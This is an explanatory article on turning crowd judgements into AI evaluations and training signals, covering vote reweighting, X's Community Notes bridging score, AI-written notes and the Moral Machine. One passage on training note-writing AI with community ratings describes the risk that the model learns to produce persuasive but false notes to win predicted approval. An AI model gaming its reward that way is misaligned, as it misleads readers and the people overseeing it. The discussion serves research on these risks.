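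| | Men | Women | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | 891 | 109 | 1,000 |
| Share preferring answer A | 60% | 40% | 57.8% |
| Weight of each vote | 0.56 | 4.59 | – |
| Votes after weighting | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Weighted votes for answer A | 300 | 200 | 500, or 50% |

Answer A wins clearly in the raw votes but ties in the balanced votes. A 57.8% win rate is a lead of about 55 points on Arena's scale.

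The correction makes the result less precise, because half of it now depends on only 109 women. The statistician Leslie Kish devised a formula for this loss. It squares the sum of the weights and divides by the sum of the squared weights:

1,000² / (891 × 0.56² + 109 × 4.59²) ≈ 388

The 1,000 weighted votes carry about as much information as 388 equally weighted ones, so the margin of error grows from about 3 percentage points to 5. If men and women had agreed, weighting would have removed most of that precision without changing the result.

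Adding more characteristics soon makes the groups too small to weight separately. Petrova and colleagues therefore used a statistical model that gives each chatbot an overall score and adjusts it for the voter's age group, ethnicity and politics. When groups differ little in the data, the method keeps these adjustments close to zero, so that a few odd votes don't produce a large adjustment. It then averages the adjustments, weighting each group by its share in the census.

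This makes better use of small groups, but it assumes that the adjustments add up, so that being over 55 has the same effect on a model's score whatever the person's ethnicity or politics. If age shifts scores in opposite directions for Republicans and Democrats, the method will miss it.

Reweighting also can't make a small group's results as reliable as a large one's. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) used HUMAINE votes on 15 models, with 14,266 votes from the largest ethnic group but only 1,392 from the smallest. Margins of error for the smallest group would be about three times as wide.

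### What weights cannot repair

Reweighting works only if the people who took part resemble the people in the same group who didn't. A woman who joined OpenAssistant in early 2023 may have had more in common with the men there than with most other women.

Suppose that interest in AI shapes preferences and sex does not. Enthusiasts prefer answer A 60% of the time and everyone else 40% of the time. If only enthusiasts vote, answer A gets 60% among both men and women, so weighting the sample to match the population's balance of men and women still gives 60%. If one person in ten is an enthusiast, the true figure for the population is 42%, so answer A wins the weighted vote but would lose if everyone voted.

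A site could correct for this by asking voters how interested they are in AI, if reliable figures existed for the whole population. That wouldn't help in this example, though, because a group with no votes counts for zero at any weight. A single vote would barely help. If one woman voted alongside 999 men, reweighting would make her vote half the result, and by Kish's formula the 1,000 votes would be only as informative as about four equally weighted votes.

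Reweighting also can't supply judgements that participants were unable to make. HUMAINE participants called a tie 65% of the time when comparing models on trust, ethics and safety, compared with 10% when choosing an overall winner. Petrova and colleagues suggest that ordinary conversations rarely bring up these qualities, which would be a problem even with a perfectly representative crowd.

### Recruiting the people who are missing

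The alternative to reweighting is to recruit people from underrepresented groups before combining the responses. HUMAINE set out to recruit similar numbers for each of its 22 groups. PRISM ran separate studies in 33 countries so that the countries with the most available workers would not dominate.

Recruitment also avoids much of the precision loss that weighting causes. A site with 500 men and 500 women gets the full precision of 1,000 votes. The site in the earlier example would need about 2,570 votes to match that precision by weighting.

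Even the members of a carefully recruited panel are partly self-selected, because they have signed up for online studies. PRISM's participants all spoke English and, as Kirk and colleagues acknowledge, were still disproportionately white, Western and educated. About 84% had already used a language model, either directly or inside another product.

Volunteer projects usually can't set quotas, but they can choose where to recruit. France's compar:IA, which the Ministry of Culture runs with the government's digital directorate, aims to reach a general French-speaking audience, partly because French data is scarce. Termignon and colleagues note that French made up only 0.16% of the training text for Meta's Llama 2 and 1.5% of the conversations in an early public dataset from Arena.

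The site is also meant to teach people about AI. After a vote, it shows the models' names, some background on each and an estimate of the energy used. Its organisers developed a workshop called Les Duels de l'IA, in which groups discuss competing answers, and more than 1,400 people have registered for the materials to run one. The site had more than 300,000 visitors between October 2024 and February 2026. According to compar:IA's data page, its public dataset contained more than 675,000 pairs of answers and about 208,000 preferences by October 2026.

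This outreach probably brings in people who would never visit Arena, but nobody can measure how well it works. compar:IA collects no personal details, to protect privacy and make it easy to join, so nobody knows who votes or can weight the votes by age, education or region. Termignon and colleagues expect that visitors are more interested in AI than most people, and that recruiting through schools and universities reinforces this.

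The questions are skewed too. Science, technology and education account for about 32% of the topics, perhaps because the site is used so much in classrooms. Questions about work are less common, since visitors know that the site may publish what they type. The organisers also suspect that visitors write short prompts to test the models and ask more about French culture than they would elsewhere.

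Attractive formatting also influences votes in a public arena. In Zilinskas and colleagues' study, a typical difference in the use of bold text raised the odds of winning by 11%, which would increase a model's chance of beating an equal from 50% to about 53%. Varied vocabulary had a larger effect, raising the odds by 17%. Adjusting for formatting, length and language moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places in the rankings. The adjusted rankings were not clearly better measures of ability, so the researchers recommend publishing both the adjusted and unadjusted rankings.

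Denmark, Sweden and Lithuania are deploying the French software, according to the Digital Public Goods Alliance, which keeps a register of open public technology. DataEthics reports that Denmark's Agency for Digitization supports the Danish version, ai-arenaen.dk. Danish speakers had good reason to want their own site, as compar:IA had received only 1,240 prompts in Danish by February 2026.

AI4Bharat, a research group at the Indian technology institute IIT Madras, runs a separate project called Indic LLM-Arena. Volunteers judge how well models handle Indian languages, including everyday mixtures such as Tamil and English, as well as local context and safety. Google Cloud supports the project, so it depends partly on a company that makes the kind of models it ranks.

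A national arena can correct a shortage of Danish or Tamil speakers, but the speakers it attracts may still be mostly young and well educated. compar:IA may in future let visitors say what broad group they belong to and how familiar they are with AI. That would make some weighting possible, although the visitors who answer would again be self-selected.

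## Community Notes: scoring by agreement between people who usually disagree

A site can reweight its votes only if it knows who cast them, and many volunteer sites don't. Community Notes, the fact-checking programme on the social network X, instead uses past ratings to work out who tends to disagree with whom. It then favours notes that people on both sides find helpful, an approach researchers call bridging.

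X, then called Twitter, launched Community Notes in January 2021 as Birdwatch. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026) lists the conditions for joining: six months of activity on X, a verified phone number and a clean record. A contributor who sees a misleading post can write a short note, usually with links to sources. Other contributors rate the note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", and can tick reasons such as "incorrect information". If the note scores well enough, X shows it to everyone beneath the post.

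At first, a simple majority of raters decided the verdict on each note. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) describes how X switched to bridging in March 2022 and told raters about the change in a banner. Since September 2022, new contributors have had to earn the right to write notes by giving ratings that match the final verdicts on other people's notes. Writers lose this right if at least three of their last five notes end up as "not helpful", according to *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026).

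Meta, YouTube and TikTok have followed X with similar programmes. Meta's *Community Notes* page, updated in September 2026, describes a version for Facebook, Instagram and Threads that relies on users instead of outside fact-checkers. Almost all the research concerns X, because X publishes its code and ratings.

### How the score works

The software turns the three possible ratings into 1, 0.5 and 0, and predicts each one with this formula:

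rating ≈ μ + rater intercept + note intercept + rater factor × note factor

The first term, μ, is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful. The rater intercept is how lenient the rater is. The two factors are positions on a line. If the rater and the note are on the same side of zero, the product of their factors is positive and raises the predicted rating, and if they are on opposite sides, the product is negative and lowers the rating. The note intercept is the helpfulness that leniency and shared viewpoint can't explain, and X uses it as the note's score.

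For example, suppose μ is 0.17, the value Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) obtained from X's full data in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*. If a rater with an intercept of 0.1 and a factor of 0.6 reads a note with an intercept of 0.3 and a factor of 0.5, the predicted rating is 0.17 + 0.1 + 0.3 + (0.6 × 0.5), or 0.87. For an equally lenient rater with a factor of −0.6, the predicted rating is 0.27.

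The software searches for the set of these values that best fits the real ratings, much as Arena's software does with Bradley–Terry scores. Nobody specifies what the line represents, but in practice it closely follows left-right politics.

In the basic model, a note needs an intercept of at least 0.4 to appear, and a note with an intercept below −0.05 counts as "not helpful". The note's factor must also lie between −0.5 and 0.5, which rules out very partisan notes. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) lists further parts of the live system, including separate models for some topics and groups and a minimum balance of helpful ratings. X may therefore still not show a note whose intercept reaches 0.4.

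The difference from a majority vote is easiest to see in a lopsided crowd. Take 100 equally lenient raters, 80 on the left and 20 on the right, who rate two notes:

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing raters who find it helpful | 80 of 80 | 56 of 80 |
| Right-wing raters who find it helpful | 0 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Average rating | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Cross-side score | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Note intercept, after subtracting μ | 0.33 | 0.53 |

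We can find the cross-side scores by placing the left-wing raters at −1 and the right-wing raters at +1. Note A's predicted rating must be 1 on the left and 0 on the right, so its score is the midpoint, 0.5, and its factor is −0.5. Note B gets 0.7 from both sides, so its score is 0.7 and its factor is zero. Only note B passes the threshold, even though note A has the higher average.

This calculation ignores regularisation, a penalty on large values that X's software adds when it fits the formula. With the penalty, and with real raters scattered along the line, note A's score would only be near 0.5. The penalty is also part of how bridging works. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) points out that it is five times as heavy on intercepts as on factors. The software therefore attributes ratings to viewpoint where it can, and only what remains counts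 towards the note's score. The penalty also pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero, so a good note can miss the threshold because too few people have rated it.

In this example, reweighting the votes so that each side counted for half would give the same 0.5 and 0.7. Bridging produces these scores without raters having to state their politics. But it gives the two sides equal weight even if one is four times as large, so a note that 80% of the public accepts can stay hidden even when the 80% are right.

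### What the notes achieve

The notes that X does show seem to be fairly good. Truong and colleagues, who are critical of the system, cite research in which community fact-checkers were about as accurate as professionals. Raters also reward evidence. In a study that Andreou and Sirivianos cite, a link to an outside source made the odds of a "helpful" rating 2.33 times as high.

A note can also slow the spread of a misleading post if it arrives early. Alimohammadi and colleagues cite a finding that posts got about 50% fewer reposts when a note appeared within 12 hours, but less than 10% fewer when it took about 48 hours. Truong and colleagues report that published notes took 26 hours on average between 2021 and January 2025, so many came too late for most of the benefit. Studies disagree about how much notes help in a post's first hours, or when the author is influential.

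Most notes never appear. X published 8.3% of those written up to January 2025. In June 2026, the figure was 10.85% among notes with at least five ratings. Many of the unpublished notes should have appeared, though some were rightly withheld. In one study cited by Truong and colleagues, 74% of misleading posts had accurate notes that users never saw.

The share of notes that X publishes varies widely by subject. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X had published 27.2% of notes about scams and fraud, 9.0% of those about COVID and vaccines, and 6.3% of those about Israel and Gaza. People of all politics dislike being cheated, so both sides readily support a warning about a fake cryptocurrency giveaway. Bridging produces fewer published notes on divisive subjects, where people most need an answer that both sides trust.

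Notes in small languages can also go unpublished because they get too few ratings. X published only 7.76% of notes in Greek, which had a median of 19 ratings each, compared with 37 for all notes. After adjusting for the number of ratings, Andreou and Sirivianos put the Greek publication rate at 11.68%, close to the overall rate. More Greek raters would probably help more than a new scoring formula.

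X keeps updating a note's score as new ratings arrive, so a published note can later disappear. Chuai and colleagues followed 43,782 published notes and found that 30.2% did. After a note was published, the number of ratings rose sharply and they became more polarised, with people who usually agreed with the note's author rating it up and people who usually disagreed rating it down. Notes on posts about politics or health, or on posts by influential users, were especially likely to disappear. Chuai and colleagues estimated what would have happened without the polarised ratings and concluded that opponents' votes had played a substantial part in the disappearances, though some of these notes may have contained errors that the first raters had missed.

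### More than one kind of disagreement

A single line can't represent every way people disagree. Two left-wing raters may have opposite views of health agencies or mainstream newspapers. If both find a note about vaccines helpful, they agree despite that difference, but the formula counts them as like-minded.

Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the basic model to a July 2026 release of 55.7 million ratings, holding back 2% of them to test its predictions. Placing raters and notes along one line reduced the typical error from 0.377 to 0.309, and adding a second line reduced it to 0.290. A third made almost no difference. They interpret the second line as trust in institutions, because notes about COVID and the war in Ukraine lie furthest along it when the model is fitted to 212.9 million ratings from June.

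Goyal, Arora and Goel at Stanford defend using a single dimension in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026). They warn that extra dimensions may pick up noise, since a typical contributor rates fewer than 1% of notes. The worry is sensible, but a second dimension improved predictions of unseen ratings, which noise would not have done. It stopped helping when Andreou and Sirivianos shuffled the ratings at random. The evidence for a second kind of disagreement is strong, though it is less certain that their name for it is right.

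The second line also predicts which notes X doesn't publish. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided left from right, X published 71.5% of those near the middle of the second line and only 11.7% of those furthest from it. Adding the line to the formula wouldn't get the furthest notes published, because their intercepts are low with or without it. X would have to decide whether a note needs support from both sides of both divides, which would be stricter than the present rule, or whether bridging one divide is enough.

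### Biased raters and organised ones

Nobody knows how helpful each real note is, so Truong and colleagues tested X's algorithm on simulated notes whose helpfulness they had set. When 2,000 unbiased raters each rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm failed to publish only 1.3% of the helpful ones. When ratings were as sparse as they are on X, it missed 30% to 40% of the helpful notes, and a similar share of the notes it published weren't helpful enough to qualify.

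Raters' honest biases made the algorithm less accurate. It missed more than 80% of helpful notes when raters varied widely in leniency, and when the notes were highly polarised, almost 80% of those it published were unhelpful by the researchers' definition.

They then added hostile raters, who rated poor notes normally but voted down good ones. X's filter ignores raters whose ratings match the final verdict less than two-thirds of the time, and it caught most of the hostile raters while they were rare. Once they made up about 12% of all raters, they began to change the verdicts, so the filter no longer caught them and the system broke down completely. A coordinated group that attacked only one side's notes had to make up about 20% of raters to suppress all of them, or as little as 5% if the other raters were polarised or chose notes in a biased way. The other side's notes were hardly affected.

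These failure rates probably overstate the everyday problem. Many of the "unhelpful" notes in the simulation narrowly missed the standard, and without hostile raters, the published notes were on average about 1% less helpful than a perfect selection. An 80% failure rate is also hard to reconcile with the research that found real published notes accurate. The results about hostile raters are more worrying, because when a quarter of raters were hostile, the targeted notes that were still published were less than half as helpful as they should have been.

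Twenty per cent of X's raters would be more than 200,000 people, but 20% of the raters on a typical note would be about seven, since the median note in Andreou and Sirivianos's data had 37 ratings. If that share is enough to suppress a single note, a small group could do it, and its members could keep good records by rating other notes honestly.

Some people have tried to organise down-voting of notes. Columbia Journalism Review reports that the owner of a Telegram channel asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note as unhelpful. The note, which corrected a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy, had become public within about three hours. About a day later it lost its "helpful" status. Nearly a third of published notes disappear anyway, so the timing doesn't prove that the appeal worked. Researchers at the Tow Center found at least twenty similar appeals on that channel and one other.

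Goyal and colleagues propose giving more weight to people whose past ratings, after adjusting for viewpoint and leniency, have tracked the quality of notes. Suppose three people's adjusted ratings of a note are +0.3, +0.3 and −0.6, which average to zero. If the third person's sensitivity to quality, estimated from past ratings, is 0.1 and the others' is 1, the estimate of the note's quality rises to about 0.27. On 45 million real ratings from before the 2024 US election, this method needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to reach the same accuracy on popular notes. It also reduced the damage from simulated attacks. But the software estimates quality from everyone's ratings, so a patient attacker could still build up a good record before attacking.

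Rewarding people for matching the verdict also has a drawback. Alimohammadi and colleagues studied what happened after X made permission to write notes depend on such matches in September 2022. The share of raters on the side of the line with fewer people fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained moved closer to the centre. Among 1,202 people active before and after the change, the correlation between shared viewpoint and ratings fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

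Alimohammadi and colleagues interpret this as conformity: people guess the likely verdict and vote for it. The numbers could also have changed because people had begun to judge notes more fairly, which was the purpose of the rule. Elon Musk also bought the company that October, so other things were changing. Still, the rule does give people an incentive to conform, and the same incentive makes it risky for other volunteer schemes to award points for agreement. The researchers would instead trust raters whose judgements are consistent, even if they consistently disagree with the majority.

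### Why agreement is not truth

Agreement is better evidence that a correction is right when it comes from people who usually disagree. If a left-wing rater and a right-wing rater both accept a correction, party loyalty is unlikely to explain it, because their loyalties would push them in opposite directions. Bridging, which scores notes by this kind of agreement, cancels out errors caused by opposing loyalties but doesn't correct errors that both sides share.

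The Community Notes formula doesn't check whether a note is accurate, so it can show a false note or hide a true one while working as designed. For example, a note might falsely say that a new stadium cost $60 million, not the $40 million given in the post, and link to a convincing but forged budget. Neither side has a reason to doubt the note, so it could easily pass. Another note might correctly say that a defeated candidate lost by 11,000 votes but stay hidden because the candidate's supporters reject it.

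"Helpful" also covers more than accuracy. A rater may mark a true note as unhelpful because it is rude, hard to follow or attached to an obvious joke. Those are good reasons to hide a note, but they make the score a poor substitute for a fact-check.

### Training an AI on the community's ratings

In June 2025, X began letting AI programs write notes. People still do all the rating, and X scores AI-written notes the same way as human-written ones. Li, De and colleagues (2025) argue in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* that this division of labour can keep the system trustworthy, because trust depends on who rates the notes rather than who writes them. Three of the researchers work on Community Notes at X.

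They also propose using the ratings to train the AI, a method they call reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF). The AI writes notes and contributors rate them. A reward model learns to predict how different kinds of people would rate a new note, and the software combines these predictions into an expected note intercept. The AI is then trained as in RLHF, with that score as the reward, and people rate the improved AI's next notes.

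The aim differs from that of ordinary RLHF. Suppose the reward model predicts that left-wing raters would give one draft 0.9 and right-wing raters would give it 0.3, while both groups would give another draft 0.7. If the AI were trained on the average opinion of a crowd that is 80% left-wing, it would learn to prefer the first draft, by 0.78 to 0.70. If both sides had equal weight, it would learn to prefer the second, by 0.70 to 0.60.

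*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) also uses the term "reinforcement learning from community feedback", but for training on citations of scientific papers, which does not depend on agreement between opposing groups.

The main danger in Li and colleagues' plan is that the AI learns to write persuasive but false notes. As in RLHF, its reward is only predicted approval. If a precise statistic raises ratings and few raters open the source, training will reward precise statistics whether or not they are correct. Anthropic's paid workers made a similar mistake when they chose answers with broken links. The problem may get worse as models improve, because a better model can assemble convincing evidence for almost any claim.

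Li and colleagues suggest having one AI argue against each note and another argue for it, so that raters can see its weak points before deciding. They also warn that the AI may settle on a bland style that offends nobody, that human writers may lose interest, and that notes may accumulate faster than people can rate them. A million ratings a month would be enough for 40 ratings on each of 25,000 notes, but only ten on each of 100,000. To save effort, the researchers suggest reusing an approved note when the same false claim appears in another post.

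### A field test of AI-written notes

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested an AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. One model searched the web and X for evidence, and another decided whether the post needed a note and, if so, wrote it. The system published 1,614 notes, labelled as AI-written, on 1,597 posts. Li and Bakker compared them with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings.

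The researchers improved the system by reading its notes and changing its instructions. They never trained it on ratings, so the test did not involve RLCF. The results therefore show how raters respond to a capable AI writer, but not what happens when the AI is trained to produce notes they rate highly.

| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |
| Share that X published | 13.07% | 18.02% |
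| Share that ended up as "not helpful" | 1.12% | 4.13% |
| Average score, all ratings | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Average score, only from people who rated every note on the post | 0.21 | 0.18 |

Human notes appeared more often, but they had a head start. X gave the AI a post only after enough users had flagged it, whereas people could write a note as soon as they noticed a problem. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. Human notes also collected more ratings, which helped because the penalty in the formula holds down the scores of notes with few ratings.

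Li and Bakker dealt with this timing problem in two ways. They first compared individual ratings, which don't depend on how many other ratings a note receives. Raters near the political centre scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human ones, and left-wing raters did much the same. Among right-wing raters, the advantage was only about 0.01. Li and Bakker describe the AI notes as better received across the political spectrum, which overstates the small difference among right-wing raters. Their fitted formula implies that raters far enough to the right preferred the human notes. Because Community Notes relies on bridging, a gain that comes mostly from the centre and left matters less than the average suggests.

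They then recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes still scored slightly higher, by a statistically significant margin, but the difference in how many notes would have passed the threshold could have been due to chance. When the same person had rated an AI note and a human note on one post, they gave both the same rating 71% of the time, preferred the AI note 15.8% of the time, and preferred the human note 13.2% of the time.

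The reasons raters ticked help explain the result. They credited AI notes with good sources and neutral language more often than human notes. Among critical ratings, 36.6% of those for AI notes called the note unnecessary, compared with 25.7% for human notes, often because the AI had corrected a joke. Raters marked AI and human notes as incorrect about equally often. Li and Bakker found that the AI notes cited somewhat more reputable sources, but a note can still misrepresent a reliable source. The test is good evidence that people approve of AI notes, but much weaker evidence that the notes are true.

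AI note writers have since become a large part of the system. Li and Bakker cite a May 2026 report in Indicator whose headline attributes half of X's notes to eight bots.

### Drafts that volunteers help to revise

In February 2026, X added "collaborative notes", in which its AI model Grok writes a draft and contributors rate it and suggest changes. Grok can then publish a new version, which contributors also rate. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) studied all 19,146 versions from the first three months and 211,850 ratings and suggestions.

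This feedback is much more detailed than a vote. About 40% of the written suggestions disputed a claim, 21% discussed whether the post needed a note, and 5% objected to the use of AI. Grok adopted about 38% of criticisms of sources but only 1% of suggestions based on personal values, so contributors can correct its facts far more easily than its judgement.

The final versions scored higher than the first drafts, and notes with more revisions improved more. De and colleagues attribute the improvement to the feedback, which is plausible, but some of it may be chance. Grok is more likely to replace a low-scoring draft, and a draft that scored badly partly by chance will tend to be followed by one that scores better, even if the revision changed nothing important.

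Despite these improvements, very few collaborative notes succeeded:

| | Collaborative | AI only | Human only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share that reached "helpful" | 1.8% | 14.1% | 9.0% |
| Median number of raters | 5 | 12 | 23 |

The main bottleneck was a shortage of ratings. X needs at least five ratings to score a note, and the median collaborative note had five raters. Each revision made the shortage worse, because only 41% of the people who rated a first version also rated the second. Raters of collaborative notes had also rated more notes on average than raters of other notes (936 compared with 252), and their views were more polarised.

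The three kinds of note mostly covered different posts, so the table doesn't show that collaboration produces worse notes. About 77% of posts with a collaborative note had no other note, perhaps because they were obscure or difficult. De and colleagues recommend carrying ratings over from one version of a note to the next and reminding earlier raters to return. Both would make better use of human attention, which is scarcer than drafts now that AI can write them in seconds.

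### Whether bridging suits chatbot answers

Bridging works on X because many people rate the same note. Most chatbot answers have only one reader, so there would be no ratings from different people to compare. A developer could show a fixed set of answers to many people, or train a reward model to predict how each side would react, as Li and colleagues propose for notes. The second method would cover far more answers, but it would rely on predicted rather than actual agreement.

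Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, tried the first method with a paid panel. They asked 7,434 Americans for their positions on four of 20 divisive issues, such as abortion and gun control, and had each person rate one AI answer per issue. The study used 1,600 answers, so about 19 people rated each.

Their rule for choosing the best answer first discards any answer if another would please one side more without pleasing the other side less. It then picks the remaining answer with the most equal approval. For example, the two sides' approval scores might be 0.9 and 0.3 for one answer, 0.70 and 0.68 for a second, and 0.5 and 0.5 for a third. The rule discards the third, despite its equal scores, because both sides like the second better. It then picks the second because its scores are closer together than the first's.

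Every issue had at least one answer that both sides rated highly. The most successful kind gave a short paragraph to each side and ended by acknowledging the trade-offs. On average, the two sides' approval of these answers differed by less than five percentage points, and was less than ten points lower than their approval of answers that took their own side. This suggests that a chatbot could be fair on political questions without annoying most of its users.

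Stray and colleagues chose questions of value, such as whether to tax carbon, and deliberately left out factual ones, such as whether the climate is changing. Giving each side a paragraph is reasonable when the question is whether to tax carbon, but it would mislead people about whether the climate is changing. A chatbot trained to win approval from both sides would need separate checks on its facts, and someone would have to decide which questions count as factual.

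Bridging also protects only the minorities that its line separates from other raters. The screen-reader users in the earlier example can't use decorated answers. If they make up 18% of both the left and the right, and everyone else approves of such answers, the answers get 0.82 from both sides and appear to bridge the political divide perfectly. The developer would need a second line for accessibility, and enough ratings from screen-reader users to find it.

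Even with perfect data, many answers shouldn't have to please opposing groups. A note on X appears to everyone who reads the post, so it makes sense to ask whether both sides accept it. A private answer can suit just the person who asked, so a dinner recipe for a vegetarian doesn't need the approval of people who eat meat. Bridging is a better fit for what all of a chatbot's users share, such as its default approach to political arguments and the rules it follows when people disagree about what it should do.

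## Moral games and citizen science

The Moral Machine, a website that opened in June 2016, asked the public whom a self-driving car should kill when its brakes fail and it cannot save everyone. In *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), the MIT-led team behind the site reported 39.61 million decisions by about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

### How the game measured preferences

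In each dilemma, the car can stay on course or swerve, and either choice kills between one and five characters. The 20 possible characters include a girl, an elderly man, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. Players click the outcome they prefer and cannot answer that both are equally bad.

A session has 13 dilemmas. According to Awad and colleagues' supplement, 12 of them test six attributes (species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status), with two dilemmas for each, and the other is completely random. The software also varies who dies if the car does nothing, whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. This gives about 26 million possible dilemmas. At the end, players see how their choices compare with everyone else's and can share the result.

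The researchers estimated the effect of each attribute as a difference between two probabilities. For age, it is

ΔP = P(spared if younger) − P(spared if older)

The result was 0.49, which means players spared the younger group about 75% of the time and the older group about 25%, since one of the two groups always survives. The comparison is fair because random assignment made younger characters jaywalkers or passengers as often as older ones.

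Players most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They had weaker preferences for women over men, for athletic people over large ones, and for the car to stay on course. When characters appeared alone, players spared criminals less often than dogs.

Awad and colleagues then grouped 130 countries by how similarly their people played. A Western cluster contained North America and much of Europe, an Eastern one included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and a Southern one combined Latin America with France and some places under French influence. The preference for sparing the young was weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one, where players also favoured women and fit people more. Players in countries with stronger institutions were less willing to spare jaywalkers.

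The players were not typical of their countries. Only 27% of those who gave their details were women, and most players were college-educated and in their twenties or thirties. Reweighting the American players to match the population by sex, age, income and education changed the direction or order of only one small effect, the preference for pedestrians over passengers. This suggests that imbalances in those four characteristics had little effect on the American results, but the reweighting did not account for other traits that might draw people to a game about driverless cars.

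Awad and colleagues warned policymakers not to treat the results as decisive. They pointed out that German guidelines from 2017 forbid distinctions based on personal features such as age, even if sparing children is popular.

### Turning players into voters

The experiment's original purpose was to describe people's preferences, as Awad said in an interview that *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) cites. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, went further and used the data to build a system that could decide new dilemmas. It works in four steps:

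1. **Collect choices.** The researchers took 18.3 million choices by 1.3 million players, about 14 each.
2. **Learn a model of each voter.** The software describes an outcome with 23 numbers, such as how many girls or doctors it involves and whether they are crossing legally. It gives each voter a weight for each number, and the weighted sum is the outcome's value to that voter. As with a reward model's scores, the gap between two values predicts the voter's choice.
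3. **Summarise.** The software averages all the voters' weights into one set.
4. **Decide.** In a new dilemma, the car picks the outcome with the highest value under the average weights. It does this only if it has no technical way out and the law doesn't settle the matter.

Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, under the summary model, voting rules would accept the same winner if they treat all voters alike, treat all options alike, and never make an option lose because it gained support. Many common rules meet these conditions, so designers don't have to argue about which of them to use. The choice is also stable, meaning that removing a losing option doesn't change the winner.

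These guarantees apply only after the averaging, which can itself reverse the majority's choice. Suppose a car must kill either two jaywalkers or one person who is crossing legally. Two voters give each life a weight of 1.3 and lawful crossing a weight of 0.3, so each values saving the jaywalkers at 2.6 and saving the lawful pedestrian at 1.6. A third voter's weights are 0.4 and 2.7, which give values of 0.8 and 3.1. Two of the three would save the jaywalkers. But the average weights are 1 and 1.1, which give 2 for the jaywalkers and 2.1 for the lawful pedestrian, so the car saves the lawful pedestrian.

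Such reversals seem to be rare in the real data. The summary picked the same winner as a vote among the individual models in 98.2% of dilemmas with two options and 95.1% of those with ten. But this test only compares models with each other, so it can't show whether the individual models represented the players accurately. In a simulation with 30 choices per voter, the learned models picked the right winner 84.3% of the time, but the real players had supplied fewer than half as many choices.

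*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018) eases this shortage by assuming that people in a group share a broad pattern of values, so each person's answers help estimate everyone else's. Another solution is to ask fewer people more questions. Noothigattu and colleagues describe a project with a Pittsburgh food charity in which a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff judged who should receive donated food. Many answered up to 100 questions, and the resulting models predicted their choices with about 90% accuracy.

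*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) argues that preferences are facts about people, and that combining such facts doesn't show what is right. Better predictions would not answer this objection. If most players would run over a homeless person to save an executive, a perfect model of the players would make the same choice. Noothigattu and colleagues hope to add ethical and legal principles that would take priority over the vote. That would help, but someone other than the voters would have to choose the principles.

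### When players can choose equality

The players' choices may not show that they wanted unequal treatment, because answers depend partly on how the question is asked. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, asked paid survey panels in the United States and Britain simpler questions. When people had to choose between killing men and killing women, 87.7% saved the women, but 97.9% of another group chose to treat both equally when given that option.

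Awad and colleagues replied that the wording had made equality too attractive. The first two options mentioned killing, while the third mentioned only treating lives equally. They argued that the third could just as accurately have said that the car would "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had also tried a more neutral version, in which the car decides whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions, but most people still wanted the car to ignore gender, fitness and status.

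The reply also included unpublished answers from 585,531 Moral Machine players. After the game, these players could move a slider for each attribute to show how much it should matter, with equal treatment in the middle. The table compares the three kinds of evidence. The paid panels' figure for age comes from Bigman and Gray's first wording, and the figures for status, fitness and gender come from their more neutral wording.

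| Whom to spare | Players' choices in the game | Players' most common slider answer | Paid panels, with equality as an option |
|---|---|---|---|
| More people over fewer | Strong preference | More people | More people |
| Younger over older | Strong preference | Younger | Equal treatment, about 80% |
| Lawful pedestrians over jaywalkers | Strong preference | Lawful | Depends on the wording |
| Higher status over lower | Clear preference | Equal treatment | Equal treatment, 84.7% |
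| Fit people over large ones | Weak preference | Equal treatment | Equal treatment, 88.8% |
| Women over men | Weak preference | Equal treatment | Equal treatment, 92.6% |

The two teams' results are closer than their exchange suggests. Both found that people want a car to ignore gender, fitness and status when given that option. The teams' main remaining disagreement is about age. The sliders may overstate the preference for the young, because each one started at an estimate based on the player's own choices in the game. The first wording used with the paid panels probably understates that preference.

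The game's results on social status are the clearest warning for anyone training a model on forced choices. Players favoured executives over homeless people when they had to pick, but rejected that rule when they saw it stated. Awad and colleagues suggest that the choices revealed an implicit bias, and that players would probably be unhappy if a car acted on it.

### Language models and the Moral Machine

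Researchers also measure language models against the players' choices. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 model versions on up to 10,000 generated dilemmas each. He calculated the same nine effects for each model as for the players, then the distance between the two sets of numbers. A model ten times as large was typically about 21% closer to the players. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer, especially the smaller ones.

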